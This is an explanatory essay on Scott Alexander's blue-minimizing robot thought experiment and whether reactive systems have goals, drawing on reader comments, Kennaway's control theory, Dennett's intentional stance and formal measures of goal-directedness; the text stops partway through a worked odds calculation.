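# When a thinking module describes a reflex-driven robot's behaviour as goals

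## The robot, its side module and the story it tells

The blue-minimizing robot is a thought experiment about whether a machine has goals and whether its own account of itself can settle the question. Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* introduced it in July 2011 on LessWrong, a web forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence, where Alexander then wrote under the name Yvain. The short post opens a series of sixteen, which LessWrong Wiki's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot (sequence)* lists in order. Most of the others deal with people, including how reward shapes behaviour, the limits of introspection, and why people deceive themselves. The robot stands in for a person from the start, as Alexander confirmed when readers asked.

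### The program

The machine carries a camera and a laser on a turret. A digital camera stores each point of a picture as three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue light, and the robot's program acts on the blue one. Written out, the program is roughly this:

```
repeat:
    move forward a fixed distance
    sweep the camera across the scene
    if the blue reading in some area > threshold:
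        stop
        fire the laser at that area
```

The program consists only of the six lines above. It keeps no record of earlier shots, does not check whether the target has gone, and does not predict what firing will do. A system like this, in which fixed rules turn the present input into an action, is a *reactive system*. The part of a system that turns inputs into actions is its *controller*, and in this robot the controller is those six lines.

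Someone watching the robot would see blue objects burn one after another and wonder what it was for. Alexander suggests that it might be a surgical robot and the blue a dye that marks cancer cells, or that the US Department of Homeland Security may have built it to fight terrorists who wear blue uniforms. In either case, the watcher is thinking about the robot in terms of its goal, and "blue-minimizer" is the natural name for it.

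The robot's name is a little imprecise even without the hologram trick. A commenter pointed out that white things also give a high blue reading, because white is high in all three colours, as do teal and fuchsia things. If the program tests only the blue number, it will fire at a white wall. Alexander's argument doesn't depend on this, but someone who had watched the robot only in places without white walls would have had no chance to notice it.

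### The module

Alexander then supposes that the robot has human-level intelligence in a side module. The module cannot read the source code and learns about itself only by watching what it does. Alexander writes that it might reach a grander version of the watcher's conclusion, that it is on a holy quest to rid the world of blue. The module is the robot's *narrator*, the part of a system that describes and explains the system's behaviour in words.

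Alexander says that the module "might" conclude that the robot is on a quest, not that every intelligent observer in its position would. The module has a long record of burnt blue things, and it gives the kind of explanation that people usually give when something keeps producing the same result.

He puts the robot through two tests. In the first, it enters a room where a grey projector displays a hologram of a blue object. The camera passes over the projector, gets a harmless reading, and moves on to the hologram. The laser fires at the hologram, but the beam goes through and the hologram remains. The robot visits the room several times with the same result, although anything really trying to reduce the amount of blue would destroy the projector.

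If the module is then taught exactly what a hologram projector is and how it works, the robot's behaviour does not change, because no line of its program consults the module. The module knows where the blue is coming from and could say how to stop it, but it still watches the laser pass through the image. Alexander does not report what it says or feels at this point. Presumably it could keep believing that its goal is to eliminate blue and blame the failures on bad aim, but it would then have to explain why it never shoots at the projector. A *goal*, in the strict sense, is an outcome that a system pursues by different means as circumstances change, and the robot has only one means, which is to fire its laser at the blue it detects.

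For the second test, someone fits a lens over the camera that inverts its colours, so that white appears as black, red as green and blue as yellow. The robot doesn't try to stop them, though it would fire at them if they approached in blue clothes. Once the lens is on, the robot doesn't compensate by aiming at whatever looks yellow. It keeps firing at whatever looks blue, so it now shoots at yellow things instead of blue ones.

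This time the module has feelings about what it sees. It notices that its vision has been inverted, and it knows that it is shooting yellow objects and failing at what it took to be its original goal. Alexander suggests that if it had earlier settled on the holy quest, it may be deeply horrified and ashamed. It will wonder why it has begun to stray and why it no longer has the will to destroy anything blue.

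The lens has changed the controller's input but not the controller, and the module mistakes the result for a failure of will. The module is well placed to avoid this mistake. If it sees through the robot's own camera, as it seems to, then it sees the laser still going wherever the picture shows blue, exactly as it did before the lens. A careful observer with that evidence would abandon the idea of a quest and write down the rule, but Alexander's module still believes in the quest and concludes that it has lapsed. So being unable to see the source code does not by itself make the module's story wrong. The module still has about the same evidence as an intelligent bystander, who could also use it well or badly.

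The robot seeks advice. Quirinus Quirrell, a character from the Harry Potter books, says that robots care only about status and power, and pretend to care about blue to impress potential allies. The economist Robin Hanson says that the robot contains several agents, one that wants to minimize blue and another that wants to minimize yellow, and that the two might agree to alternate days. Anna Salamon, who writes about practical rationality, says that robots are not automatically strategic and that this one must learn techniques for staying focused on its goal. These are jokes about the explanations that LessWrong's readers liked to give when people fail to do what they say they want. All three advisers assume that the robot wants something, and none of them asks about the lens. Alexander allows that each is partly right, but he thinks the mistake began earlier, with the name "blue-minimizing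 robot".

### What the story leaves open

One reader of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* asked whether the module can control the robot's actions or can only watch and then ask, "why did I do that?" Alexander replied that the robot was a metaphor for people, and that he meant to argue that people's thoughts and words are a by-product of the processes that determine their behaviour. Another reader pointed out that, on this view, the module experiences the robot's actions but has no effect on them. Philosophers call such a thing an *epiphenomenon*, a product of a system that has no effects of its own. The first reader still had doubts. People do misjudge their own reasons, but the claim that the thinking part of a person has no effect on what the person does is much stronger, and a module that passive may be a poor metaphor.

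The post is not entirely consistent about what the module controls. The module does not aim the laser, yet the robot *goes* to Quirrell, and the program has no line about visiting anybody. Taken literally, the post gives the module the use of the wheels and a voice, while the laser responds only to the camera. Alexander was probably just setting up his joke. But the voice does matter, as a different reader noticed in calling the whole example misleading. "Rather stupid blue-minimizer" is a good summary of the robot's outward behaviour only as long as the module has no way to communicate. Once it has a loudspeaker or a display, what it says is also part of the robot's behaviour, and the summary doesn't cover that.

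One reader complained that the post never specifies what goals, if any, the module has, and argued that it must have some, such as truth-seeking, because human-level intelligence implies them. Another thought that the module and its goals should count as part of the robot's code, since otherwise the story is only about a person watching a robot. The best evidence in the text that the module has goals is its shame. Shame requires a standard that one has fallen short of, so by the time of the lens the module does care about destroying blue things, or believes that it does. Alexander does not say whether it cared before it read a quest into its own behaviour or came to care by doing so. If it cared before, it has a motive of its own that happens to match the laser's habits.

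A third group of questions asked whether the robot contains two programs that never interact, one for shooting and one for thinking, and whether the thinking program could rewrite the shooting one. One commenter found it odd to say that a robot with human-level insight into itself fires without reflection, and argued that the description makes sense only if "the robot" refers to two largely separate systems. This seems right, and the post's wording supports it. When Alexander writes that the robot will know it is shooting yellow objects, it is the module that knows this, while the controller does the shooting.

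### Access and influence

The answers to most of these questions depend on what passes between the controller and the narrator, and in which direction. The narrator has *access* if it receives information from inside the controller that an outside observer could not see. It has *influence* if its descriptions or conclusions change what the controller does.

The module would have some access to the controller's workings if it could read the threshold or see the comparison that sets off the laser. Seeing through the camera is not enough, because the picture is the controller's input, and a bystander with a screen wired to the camera would see the same thing. Influence does not require giving commands. A module that could not aim the laser would still have some influence if it could nudge the threshold up or down, or if its conclusions slowly altered the program without its ever noticing.

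A narrator can have either of these without the other, which gives four kinds.

| | No influence | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| **No access** | Guesses from behaviour, and the guess changes nothing. **The robot's module.** | Guesses from behaviour, and the guess then steers the controller. |
| **Access** | Can report how the controller works, but cannot alter it. | Can report how the controller works, and can alter it. |

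The placement of the module follows the post's main line and Alexander's reply, and leaves out the trip to Quirrell. The other three kinds can be pictured as changes to the same robot. If the module can only view the code, then in the hologram room it will correctly say that the blue reading has passed the threshold and that the laser is about to fire at an image made of light, but the laser will still fire. This module has no reason to feel that its will has failed under the lens, because it can see that its will played no part.

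Suppose instead that the module can't see the code but can control the laser. After years of watching itself burn blue things, it has concluded that its goal is to eliminate them. It knows what a projector is, so it aims the laser at the projector. When someone fits the lens, it makes the laser spare whatever looks blue and burn whatever looks yellow. Its guess about the original program is still wrong, but the robot now behaves as a blue-minimizer would. A module that could both read the code and control the laser could see that the code never contained this goal, and could then choose whether to add it.

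Some of Alexander's remarks about people belong in a different box from his robot. In the comments under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, he compares thoughts to the status messages a program prints while it runs, such as "50% complete", rather than to the lines of code that do the work. His example is a person choosing a sandwich shop. Hidden processes choose the shop because they have registered that its food is low in calories. They then produce the sentence "I should go there because it's low calorie", and the person later repeats the reason to a friend. In his account, the sentence gives the correct cause of the visit but does not help bring it about, which puts the example in the lower left box. The module with its holy quest is in the upper left. The narrator lacks influence in both cases, but it has access to the real cause only in the sandwich example. Evidence about actual people is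 needed to decide which picture fits them better, or whether either does.

People who agree on all the facts about the robot still disagree about what the module's story amounts to. Alexander holds that the robot has only a program and no goal, so the story is a mistake from the start. Others hold that a goal can be a real pattern in what a system does, in which case the module can be right or wrong about it, as any observer can. Some readers of the post took the module to be the true agent, with its own preferences, and thought that firing the laser was no more its action than a knee-jerk is a patient's. If the module's story can affect the controller, a story that began as a bad guess may also produce the goal it describes.

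## The view that there is no goal, only a program

Alexander himself thinks the robot has no goal for its module to be right or wrong about. It has only a program, whose usual result looks like a goal to anyone who hasn't seen the code. He reaches this view through the three advisers, whose jokes each contain a serious theory.

### Three advisers and one mistake

Quirrell's theory is that stated aims hide status-seeking. A person who constantly talks about poverty but never gives money away might want their friends' admiration. If this were true of the robot, its firing should depend on who is watching, but no line of the program refers to an audience.

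Hanson's theory puts several agents in one body. If that were true of the robot, it should change targets when one agent overpowers another or when they strike a bargain. Instead, a lens changed its targets, and it will go back to blue things once someone removes the lens. Alexander had some sympathy for theories like Hanson's, having written about quarrels between parts of a mind in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (2010). But he had also argued that people should side with their conscious aims against their unconscious ones, and Hanson and others had told him that a compromise would be fairer. Later in the blue-robot series, he replied that compromise only makes sense with something that has preferences. Even if some quirk of the weather always steered tornadoes towards towns, they would not want to destroy the towns, and they would not keep a bargain to spare them in return for a few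 empty villages.

Salamon's theory is that the goal is real but the robot lacks the skill to pursue it, so teaching should help. The hologram room is already a test of this, and the module's lesson about projectors did not change the robot's behaviour.

Each theory explains why the robot's conduct doesn't match its goal, but Alexander denies that the robot has a goal. He calls it a *behaviour-executor*, a system that carries out its program without maximising or minimising anything. He contrasts it with a *utility-maximiser*, which chooses the action it expects to lead to the outcomes it ranks highest. A utility-maximiser that preferred worlds with less blue would need some model of its surroundings, a forecast of what each possible action would do, and a way to compare the forecasts. In the hologram room, it would predict that firing at the projector would reduce the amount of blue and firing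 at the image would not. The robot makes no forecasts. The two machines might still behave identically in a field full of blue uniforms, and only an unusual situation would reveal the difference.

### Exceptions, makers and hackers

One way to keep the name "blue-minimizer" is to add exceptions to it. After the hologram and the lens, the robot's goal becomes to minimize whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except when holograms are involved. Alexander calls this overfitting, a statistical term for fitting a curve so closely to existing data that it also fits their random variation and predicts new data poorly.

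Readers of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* tried to describe the robot's behaviour as a preference. One proposed that it at least prefers seeing blue and shooting to seeing blue and not shooting. Another imagined a blue-tinted mirror in front of it, which would make it shoot itself and lose its power to shoot. That seemed to be no objection, because a destroyed robot sees no blue either. But if the camera is indestructible and the gun isn't, the robot shoots the mirror, loses its gun, and afterwards sees blue without shooting. Perhaps, then, it prefers *trying* to shoot. But it would fire just as readily if the shot were going to wreck its program and end the trying too. At this point one participant was inclined to agree that goals could not describe the behaviour. The readers had to revise the preference to fit new cases, while the six-line program predicted all of them without revision.

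A different reader proposed defining the goal as whatever the program does. By this definition, if a bug made the robot miss a blue object every ten days, missing it would be part of the goal. No example can refute the definition, because it fits any behaviour. When someone suggested inferring people's aims from their actions in the same way, another reader replied sarcastically that persuading people to sign up for cryonics (freezing the newly dead in the hope of reviving them later) must be a waste of time, since anyone who wanted to live would have signed up already.

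Alexander's second argument is that the purpose belonged to the people who built the machine. In his example, the Department of Homeland Security wanted to stop terrorists who wore blue and had no holograms or colour-inverting lenses, so it chose code that would work under those conditions. He says that crediting the robot with the department's goal confuses two levels, because the code specifies what the robot does but not why. One reader joked that blue aliens who thrived on laser energy would take the same machine for an automatic baby feeder, though its program would be identical.

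This argument is weaker than the first. As another reader objected, the department and the robot can have different goals. Children get many of their goals from their parents and still have them. In his reply to this reader, Alexander gave the criterion he needed to distinguish having a goal from merely serving one.

Alexander asked the reader to imagine Robot-1, which does have a goal, killing terrorists. If a hacker tries to reprogram it to make cars, Robot-1 will do anything it can to prevent this, because a robot that makes cars leaves more terrorists alive. The blue robot would not remove the colour-inverting lens even if it had an arm. It also would not fire at someone who came to rewrite its code, so "following its program" cannot be its goal either. Alexander also considered the suggestion that it wants to *see* less blue. A robot with that goal would fire once, at its own camera,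 and then sit still until someone turned it off. A reader fairly objected that people don't take similar shortcuts to many of their own goals, and that a system can have a goal and pursue it inefficiently.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, made the same point in a comment on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. He wrote that the robot has no model of the world with which to predict the consequences of its choices, so it doesn't steer the universe to any particular place when the context changes.

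Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, then described a robot that is a utility-maximiser by construction but would behave much like Alexander's. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and prefers worlds without blue cells to worlds with them. It would fire at holograms exactly as Alexander's robot does, because it always expects the next shot to work. It would probably let the hacker pass too, since nothing in its grid represents its own program. A machine can therefore fail Alexander's tests either because it has no goal or because it has a goal and a poor model of the world. This ambiguity is harmless for Alexander's robot, since he wrote out its program and it contains no forecast, but it matters a good deal for people, because nobody has read their code.

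### The cookie and the astronaut

Later in the series, Alexander tried the same tests on people, using imaginary buttons. He pictures himself on a diet, feeling an urge to eat a cookie in front of him. If the cookie were taken away and he had a red button that would teleport one from the shop into his stomach, he would feel no urge to press it. He would press a green button that removed his urge to eat cookies without hesitation, even though he would then eat fewer of them. And if someone took the cookie and distracted him until he forgot about it, he would not be upset when he remembered. The urge depends on the cookie being in front of him, much as the laser depends on blue being in the picture. Alexander concludes that it is only an urge, not a preference.

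Timmy wants to be an astronaut. He would press a button that made him one, but he would avoid a button that removed the wish, because then he would never become an astronaut. If he got distracted and missed the applications to astronaut school, he would be angry afterwards. Psychiatrists call a wish like Timmy's *ego-syntonic*, meaning the person accepts it as their own, and an urge like the dieter's *ego-dystonic*.

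Alexander does not think that people are entirely like the blue robot. He thinks their ego-syntonic aims function "to some degree" like real preferences but often have little influence on daily life. His example is someone who believes that helping others is the most important thing but gives away much less than half their income.

The sharpest objection came from a reader who pointed out that someone who craves heroin will invent new ways of getting it, not just repeat those that have worked before. This fits Yudkowsky's description of steering, and it makes the craving a goal in the strict sense, since the outcome stays fixed while the means change. *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, a later LessWrong essay, likewise says that an appealing idea, such as eating candy, naturally leads to planning how to get some. Alexander reports nearly the opposite about his cookie.

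Another reader used the second button to defend the distinction, arguing that people who want peace on earth would refuse to have that desire removed, while an addict might press the button and consider the problem solved. But a third reader hated procrastinating and still avoided trying techniques to overcome it, for fear that they might work. This unwanted habit appears to resist removal, just as Robot-1 does when the hacker arrives. Alexander conceded that his model was too simplistic and that he would have to think about it more.

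The anger test is also unreliable. A reader pointed out that a paperclip maximiser, a stock example of an AI that cares only about making paperclips, would not get upset if a supernova destroyed some of its factories, even though this would greatly set back its goal. Anger may be a way of signalling to other people, in which case its absence is weak evidence that there was no goal.

The buttons seem to measure whether a person endorses a wish. An addict who would gladly be rid of a craving for heroin does not endorse it, but can still pursue the drug with great ingenuity. Alexander's two marks of a goal, that it survives a change of context and that it resists removal, go together in Robot-1 and in Timmy, but an addict's craving can have the first without the second.

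### Why anyone sees a goal at all

Alexander argues that observers all give the robot a goal, even if it has none, because assuming a goal lets them make excellent predictions with little effort. He plays *Civilization IV*, a strategy game in which a computer runs the rival empires. He has never seen the game's code, but guesses that it runs to thousands or millions of lines and that, even if he understood them, he could not work out the next move by hand in a reasonable time. Yet he predicts the computer's moves quite well by supposing that it wants to win. He expects it to attack if he leaves a border city undefended, and to build pikemen if he builds an army with many mounted units.

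The same shortcut works for people. Nobody could predict what Barack Obama, then the US president, would do the next day by tracing every synapse in his brain, but anyone could be confident that he would not drop a nuclear bomb on Toronto, because that would defeat all his known purposes. It also works for the heart. Few doctors remember every reflex that controls it, but they seldom go far wrong by assuming it will do whatever pumps blood effectively. One of Alexander's readers noted that the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance.

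According to Alexander, the success of explaining behaviour by goals is no evidence that the goals exist. We use this shortcut on other people because modelling them as behaviour-executors is hopelessly difficult, and it fails when the program and the supposed goal would lead to different behaviour.

Alexander then argues that people apply the shortcut to themselves. They infer from what they have done what they must have been after, and expect to go on pursuing it. When they don't, they are as puzzled as the module under the lens, and start to wonder about their willpower. *The limits of introspection* (2011), a later post in the series, states outright that the goals people find by looking inward come from the same machinery that infers other people's goals to predict what they will do. Alexander bases the claim on the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review of experiments in which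 people misreported the causes of their own behaviour.

People who guess wrongly about why they did something may still have had a goal and misidentified it. A customer who wrongly says they chose a pair of stockings for the fabric may still have wanted stockings. Bad introspection therefore doesn't show that people have no goals, and Alexander needs a separate argument that there was no goal to report.

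### Thoughts as status messages

Comparing verbal thoughts to a program's status messages goes further still, because it concerns what thoughts do as well as whether they are accurate. In the sandwich-shop example, the stated reason is correct but plays no part in producing the behaviour. At that point, Alexander's evidence for this was mostly the wording of the thought. People think "I think I'll go to Subway tonight", which is already phrased for conversation. If the thought existed to run the brain, he joked, it might read more like a memo from the prefrontal cortex asking the speech area to adjust its verbal behaviour accordingly.

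Elsewhere in the series, Alexander describes the causal structure more exactly. Suppose someone thinks "I should go to McDonald's" and then goes. Alexander prefers to say that past meals cause the thought and, separately, the visit, whereas the natural account is that past meals cause the thought and the thought causes the visit. Thoughts and actions usually agree because similar rewards have shaped both. They differ over things like learning Swahili, where announcing the plan takes no effort and studying the grammar book is dull.

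One reader found the sandwich example alien. When this reader picks a shop, the names and logos of nearby places come to mind with feelings attached, and an image of annoying health freaks counts in favour of "tasty" and against "low calorie". The reader usually decides without words, and inner speech starts only when the process gets stuck, to get it moving again. This partly supports Alexander's view, since most of the choosing happens without sentences. But if inner speech can restart a stuck decision, it influences the decision, unlike a status message. Alexander replied that his idea held for any mental activity open to the conscious mind, in images or in words, and that such activity mainly helps people to build a social story about what they do. He added that he was only asserting a possibility for now.

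His own later advice fits badly with this view. He suggests that if you want to learn Swahili, you should tell all your friends you are starting today, because the prospect of looking stupid may then get you to study. He describes the announcement as an output of the mind that also becomes one of its inputs. Words that work this way are part of the causal chain that leads to behaviour. Some of the wider evidence also counts against him. In *Do Conscious Thoughts Cause Behavior?* (2011), the psychologists Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs surveyed evidence that conscious thoughts can cause behaviour. In *Conscious Thoughts and the Causation of Behavior* (2015), they added that experiments on arbitrary finger movements are a poor guide to human action, most of which is more meaningful and often planned.

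### What else goes if goals go

In *Secrets of the eliminati* (2011), Alexander related his view to two philosophical positions on goals, both open to people who don't believe in souls. *Reductionists* hope to find goals in smaller parts, as an engineer could point to the lines of code in a utility-maximising AI that rank its outcomes. *Eliminativists* expect to find no such parts. The blue robot is Alexander's model for eliminativism because its supposed goal is only a rough generalisation from its behaviour in a limited range of situations.

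Alexander extends this view to ordinary preferences. If he eats dinner at six every day, he can say that he prefers to eat at six, but this preference only summarises the dinners and does not explain them. He also thinks it is wrong to assume that people have a single underlying attitude to death. Some people rely on this assumption when they argue that anyone who runs from a burning building must fear death and so ought to sign up for cryonics. One could equally argue that people who don't sign up must not mind death much, and ask why they run from fires. Fire makes people flee, the thought of old age does not make them buy cryonics, and there may be no underlying attitude that explains either response.

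A reader showed that this case is weaker than it seems. Let *V* be the value someone places on a longer life, *p* the chance that an action secures it, and *c* the value of what they give up to take that action. The person should act whenever *pV* is greater than *c*. Leaving a burning building has a *p* close to 1 and takes only a short run. Cryonics costs a lot of money, and even its supporters put *p* much lower. A person with the same *V* in both cases can therefore run from the fire and refuse to pay for freezing without being inconsistent.

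Alexander's example of the ghost sceptic holds up better. A man who knows that there are no ghosts is still uneasy in a haunted house. If his head contained one variable for belief in ghosts, it would have to read zero when he addresses the Skeptics Association and one when he flees a creaky staircase at midnight. Two habits with different rewards explain him more easily: disbelief makes him feel modern, and staying on the staircase frightens him. (One reader would have run precisely because a ghost was out of the question and something else had made the noise.)

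*Tendencies in reflective equilibrium* (2011) combines the overfitting argument with the removal test. Bob says that ten years is a fair sentence for a homeless man who steals $1,000. Later, having forgotten this, he says that five years is fair for a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000. An equation with enough terms, including one for how hungry Bob is, could reproduce his answers. Alexander does not call this equation Bob's preference, because Bob would be horrified to see it and would have surgery to get rid of it. He would rather say that Bob has several tendencies, including one towards consistency, and that the nearest thing to a preference is whatever remains after Bob reflects on them together.

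Some readers thought that this way of talking would undermine more than goals. One argued that if goals are only a convenient manner of speaking, beliefs look just as doubtful, and truth-seeking doubly so, since it is a goal about beliefs. This reader had been trying to find out the truth about the blue robot, and the view seemed to imply that there was no such activity. Another asked, under *Secrets of the eliminati*, what would become of rationality, the forum's declared subject, without beliefs and desires to be rational about. Alexander didn't have a full answer. He wrote under *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium* that he was avoiding words that implied beliefs exist because he was unsure whether they do. When readers complained that eliminativism can't tell anyone what to do, he answered that a theory can still be useful by ruling out mistaken approaches. Evolutionary psychology did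 this when it stopped people from treating beauty as a property that some women simply possess.

The objection does not prove that people have goals, since a conclusion can be awkward for the person who reaches it and still be correct. But it does give a reason to question the definition. The reader who worried about truth-seeking also remarked that if human beings fail some technical standard for having goals, such as the consistent rankings that utility theory requires, we can easily discard the standard. Alexander's tests require something close to that standard. People can fall short of it and still have less orderly goals, which change with how hungry they are and who they are with, but still lead them to look for another route when the first one is blocked.

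The missing line of code settles less than *Secrets of the eliminati* suggests. One reader thought that an instruction to compare a blue reading with a threshold and fire looked at least remotely like a goal. Another replied that the camera's blue signal could be wired through an amplifier straight to the laser, which would give the robot the same apparent goal with no conditional instruction. A third compared preferences to a red pixel in a compressed image file, which is red even though no single bit of the file makes it so. This last group of critics judges the matter by prediction. They already get good results by supposing that other people have preferences, and one of them said that arguments about theory would not change this. To persuade them, an eliminativist would have to produce a rival model that predicted people better.

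## The view that the goal is a real pattern the narrator can get right or wrong

Richard Kennaway, who had written about control theory on LessWrong, thought Alexander's argument proved too much. In a comment on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, he wrote that concluding the robot has no goal because it runs a program is like concluding it has no goal because it consists of atoms. Optics explains rainbows without showing that they don't exist, whereas a good explanation of stories about kobolds, the goblins of German folklore, shows that there are none. Kennaway thought goals, like rainbows, still exist after they have been explained. On this view, the module doesn't create the robot's goal by describing it, but can describe that goal correctly or incorrectly.

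### A quantity held near a set value

A feedback loop compares a measured quantity with a set value and acts to shrink the difference. For Kennaway, a goal is a quantity that such a loop keeps at its set value. This is looser than the strict sense, because a loop may have only one means of acting. For the robot, he took the quantity to be the number of blue objects and the set value to be zero. Firing the laser lowers the number wherever lasers destroy blue objects. The robot has this goal without being aware of it, and it has no further goal of being the best possible destroyer of blue objects, though its designers may have wanted that.

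Alexander objected that he could find no such quantity in the program, which has a stimulus (blue) and a response (firing) but nothing that counts blue objects. Kennaway answered with the example of a room thermostat. On a workbench, a thermostat is also just a stimulus and a response, since an experimenter can warm or cool the sensor and watch a switch open and close. On the wall of a heated room, the switch runs the boiler, which warms the room and therefore the sensor. The experimenter can no longer easily set the sensor's temperature, because the boiler makes up for whatever they do. Part of this loop runs through the room, so nobody could find all of it by studying the device alone.

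If someone puts a candle near the thermostat's sensor, the boiler runs less, the sensor stays at its set temperature and the rest of the room gets colder. A visitor who didn't know about the thermostat might conclude that candles make rooms colder. In the simplest case, let *p* be the temperature at the sensor, *o* the boiler's contribution to it, *d* the candle's contribution and *r* the set value. Then *p* = *o* + *d*, and since the loop keeps *p* close to *r*, *o* must be close to *r* − *d*. The boiler's contribution therefore falls as the candle's rises, while the sensor temperature barely changes. Kennaway thought that psychologists who record only stimuli and responses notice this relationship without recognising the goal behind it.

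Alexander and Kennaway did not settle whether the blue robot contains a loop of this kind. Alexander believed at one point that they had agreed that the thermostat was a control system and the robot wasn't. But Kennaway had already said that the robot was a control system and nothing else, though he granted that Alexander had designed it to look as much like a stimulus-response device as possible. Another reader, who knew the theory well, noted that the program's instructions were to scan and shoot, not to notice when there is too much blue and get rid of it, and thought the question was hard to decide without more detail.

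Each device's code has a threshold and one response, so the difference must lie in how reliably the response affects the sensor's later readings. In a field of blue uniforms, a burnt uniform stops giving a blue reading, and one that survives will probably draw another shot on the next sweep. This is a feedback loop, but a loose one, because the robot also keeps moving forward and may leave a surviving target behind. With the hologram, the laser has no effect on the reading, so there is no feedback. Kennaway responded to cases like this by saying that a control system can meet a disturbance too strong for it. Whether it is still a control system at that moment seemed to him a question about words, like whether a table with a broken leg is still a table.

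Kennaway's candle example, however, counts against the name he gave the goal. When the candle warms the thermostat's sensor, the thermostat keeps controlling the temperature there and lets the rest of the room go cold. By the same reasoning, the robot controls the blue reading from its camera, and it controls the number of blue objects only while that number tracks the reading. The colour-inverting lens breaks this link, and the robot goes on removing whatever produces the reading. The module would then be right that the robot has a goal, in Kennaway's sense, but wrong about which one. The module would also have no reason to be ashamed, because the loop works as well with the lens as without it.

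Alexander agreed that the robot had goals if that was what Kennaway meant by the word, and said he would restate his thesis to say that they were neither reflective nor independent of context. Their disagreement about the robot is therefore largely about the word "goal", but they also disagree in substance about people. Kennaway follows perceptual control theory, which describes a person as a hierarchy of loops, fewer than a dozen levels deep, in which higher loops adjust the set values of lower ones. Alexander asked how that would explain an animal that has no interest in heroin until it tries some and then prefers it to food and water. He also complained that every example he had found concerned simple movements.

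### A pattern worth betting on

Dennett's version of the view, in *True Believers* (1981), doesn't require a loop. He describes the intentional stance as a procedure. The observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants given what it believes. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively this way really does have beliefs and desires. Observers can choose whether to use the procedure, but whether its predictions come true is an objective fact.

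Attributing a goal to something has to improve prediction, or everything would qualify as having goals. A lectern in a lecture hall could be said to believe that it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want to stay there, which would make its behaviour perfectly rational. Dennett excludes the lectern because everyone already knew that it would stay put, so the beliefs and desires add no predictive power. The quest that the module describes has to meet the same standard. A story composed to fit a pile of burnt blue things doesn't meet it until the story predicts a shot that the module could not have predicted as easily without it.

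Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives a way to measure the gain. Listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form bars, a much shorter description is that each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, with a list of the few exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Exceptions lengthen the description, and with enough of them it is no longer shorter than the full list.

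He then considers a world whose mechanism is completely known. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a single rule determines everything that happens by turning each cell of a grid on or off according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. Yet a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer that plays chess. Predicting its next move from the rule would mean following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, but someone who supposes that it wants to win only has to look for a good move. Seeing the code therefore doesn't show that there is no goal, since here the whole mechanism is visible and assuming a goal still makes prediction much easier.

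Naming a goal barely shortens the description of the blue robot, because its program is only six lines long. "It wants less blue" is hardly shorter than "it fires at blue readings", and it makes worse predictions about holograms and lenses. Orseau, McGill and Legg, in *Agents and Devices* (2018), treat the thermostat as a borderline case for a similar reason, since a rule about when to start heating and a goal of staying near the set temperature are about equally simple. They contrast it with the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which reacts to the board and can play well without searching ahead. Describing the network mechanically would take a vast list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but describing its goal, to win at Go, takes a few words. By this standard a purely reactive system can have a goal, which Alexander's demand for forecasts would rule out.

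In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a firmer rule, the "unity condition", which allows us to explain behaviour by wants only when the wants unite episodes that have nothing simpler in common. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus sets off one kind of movement, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal might get food by many kinds of movement, in surroundings that have nothing in common except that it can do something there to get fed. An observer who says that this animal wants food can predict that it will go after a rabbit somehow.

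The blue robot is like the sea creature, and Bennett's condition is close to the strict sense of a goal. A reader of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* made nearly the same distinction, remarking that if the robot could learn to destroy projectors and adapt to lenses, the claim that it wants to minimize blue would explain something. Bennett would therefore reject the module's story, as Alexander does, but Bennett's reason doesn't apply to people, who get their food in many ways.

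Philosophers and AI researchers still disagree about how much successful prediction proves. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of treating a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system is really like. That view is close to what Alexander says about his computer opponents in *Civilization IV*, but it is hard to reconcile with Dennett's claim that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable from this stance.

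### The module bets on itself

A narrator can take the intentional stance towards the system it belongs to. Dennett thought that any being that observes, theorises and communicates must take this stance towards itself, although it can also view itself as a mechanism. The module therefore can't avoid crediting itself with beliefs, but it doesn't have to treat the laser the same way. It can investigate from outside whether the laser serves a goal, by comparing how well a goal and a rule predict the next shot.

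Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a formula. Let *G* be the probability of the recorded actions under descriptions in terms of goals, and *R* their probability under descriptions in terms of rules. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is *G* / (*G* + *R*). Both *G* and *R* are averages over many candidates, and the imagined agents sometimes choose badly, so one mistake does not rule out a goal. They tried the method on a triangle moving through a grid of walls and coloured balloons. The candidate goals were the four balloons, and there were about 10<sup>14</sup> candidate rules, each giving a next move for every combination of the last move and whatever lay in front of the triangle. A goal was the better description of some paths, and a rule was the better description of others. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness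 in AI Systems* (2024) extends the approach to more complex environments and notes that the original test used only small grids.

An illustration with invented numbers shows what the module could do without ever seeing its code. Suppose that after years of burning blue things it gives odds of 19 to 1 to "it wants less blue" over "it fires at blue readings". In an ordinary room both descriptions predict the same shots with the same confidence, so another thousand ordinary rooms would leave the odds at 19 to 1. Then the robot enters the hologram room. The module knows how projectors work, and it expects anything that wants less blue to aim at the projector. Allowing for mistakes, it reckons that "it wants less blue" gives a shot at the hologram a probability of 0.1, while "it fires at blue readings" gives it 0.99. Each time the laser hits the hologram, the module should multiply its odds by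 0.1/0.99:

19 × (0.1 / 0.99)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.02

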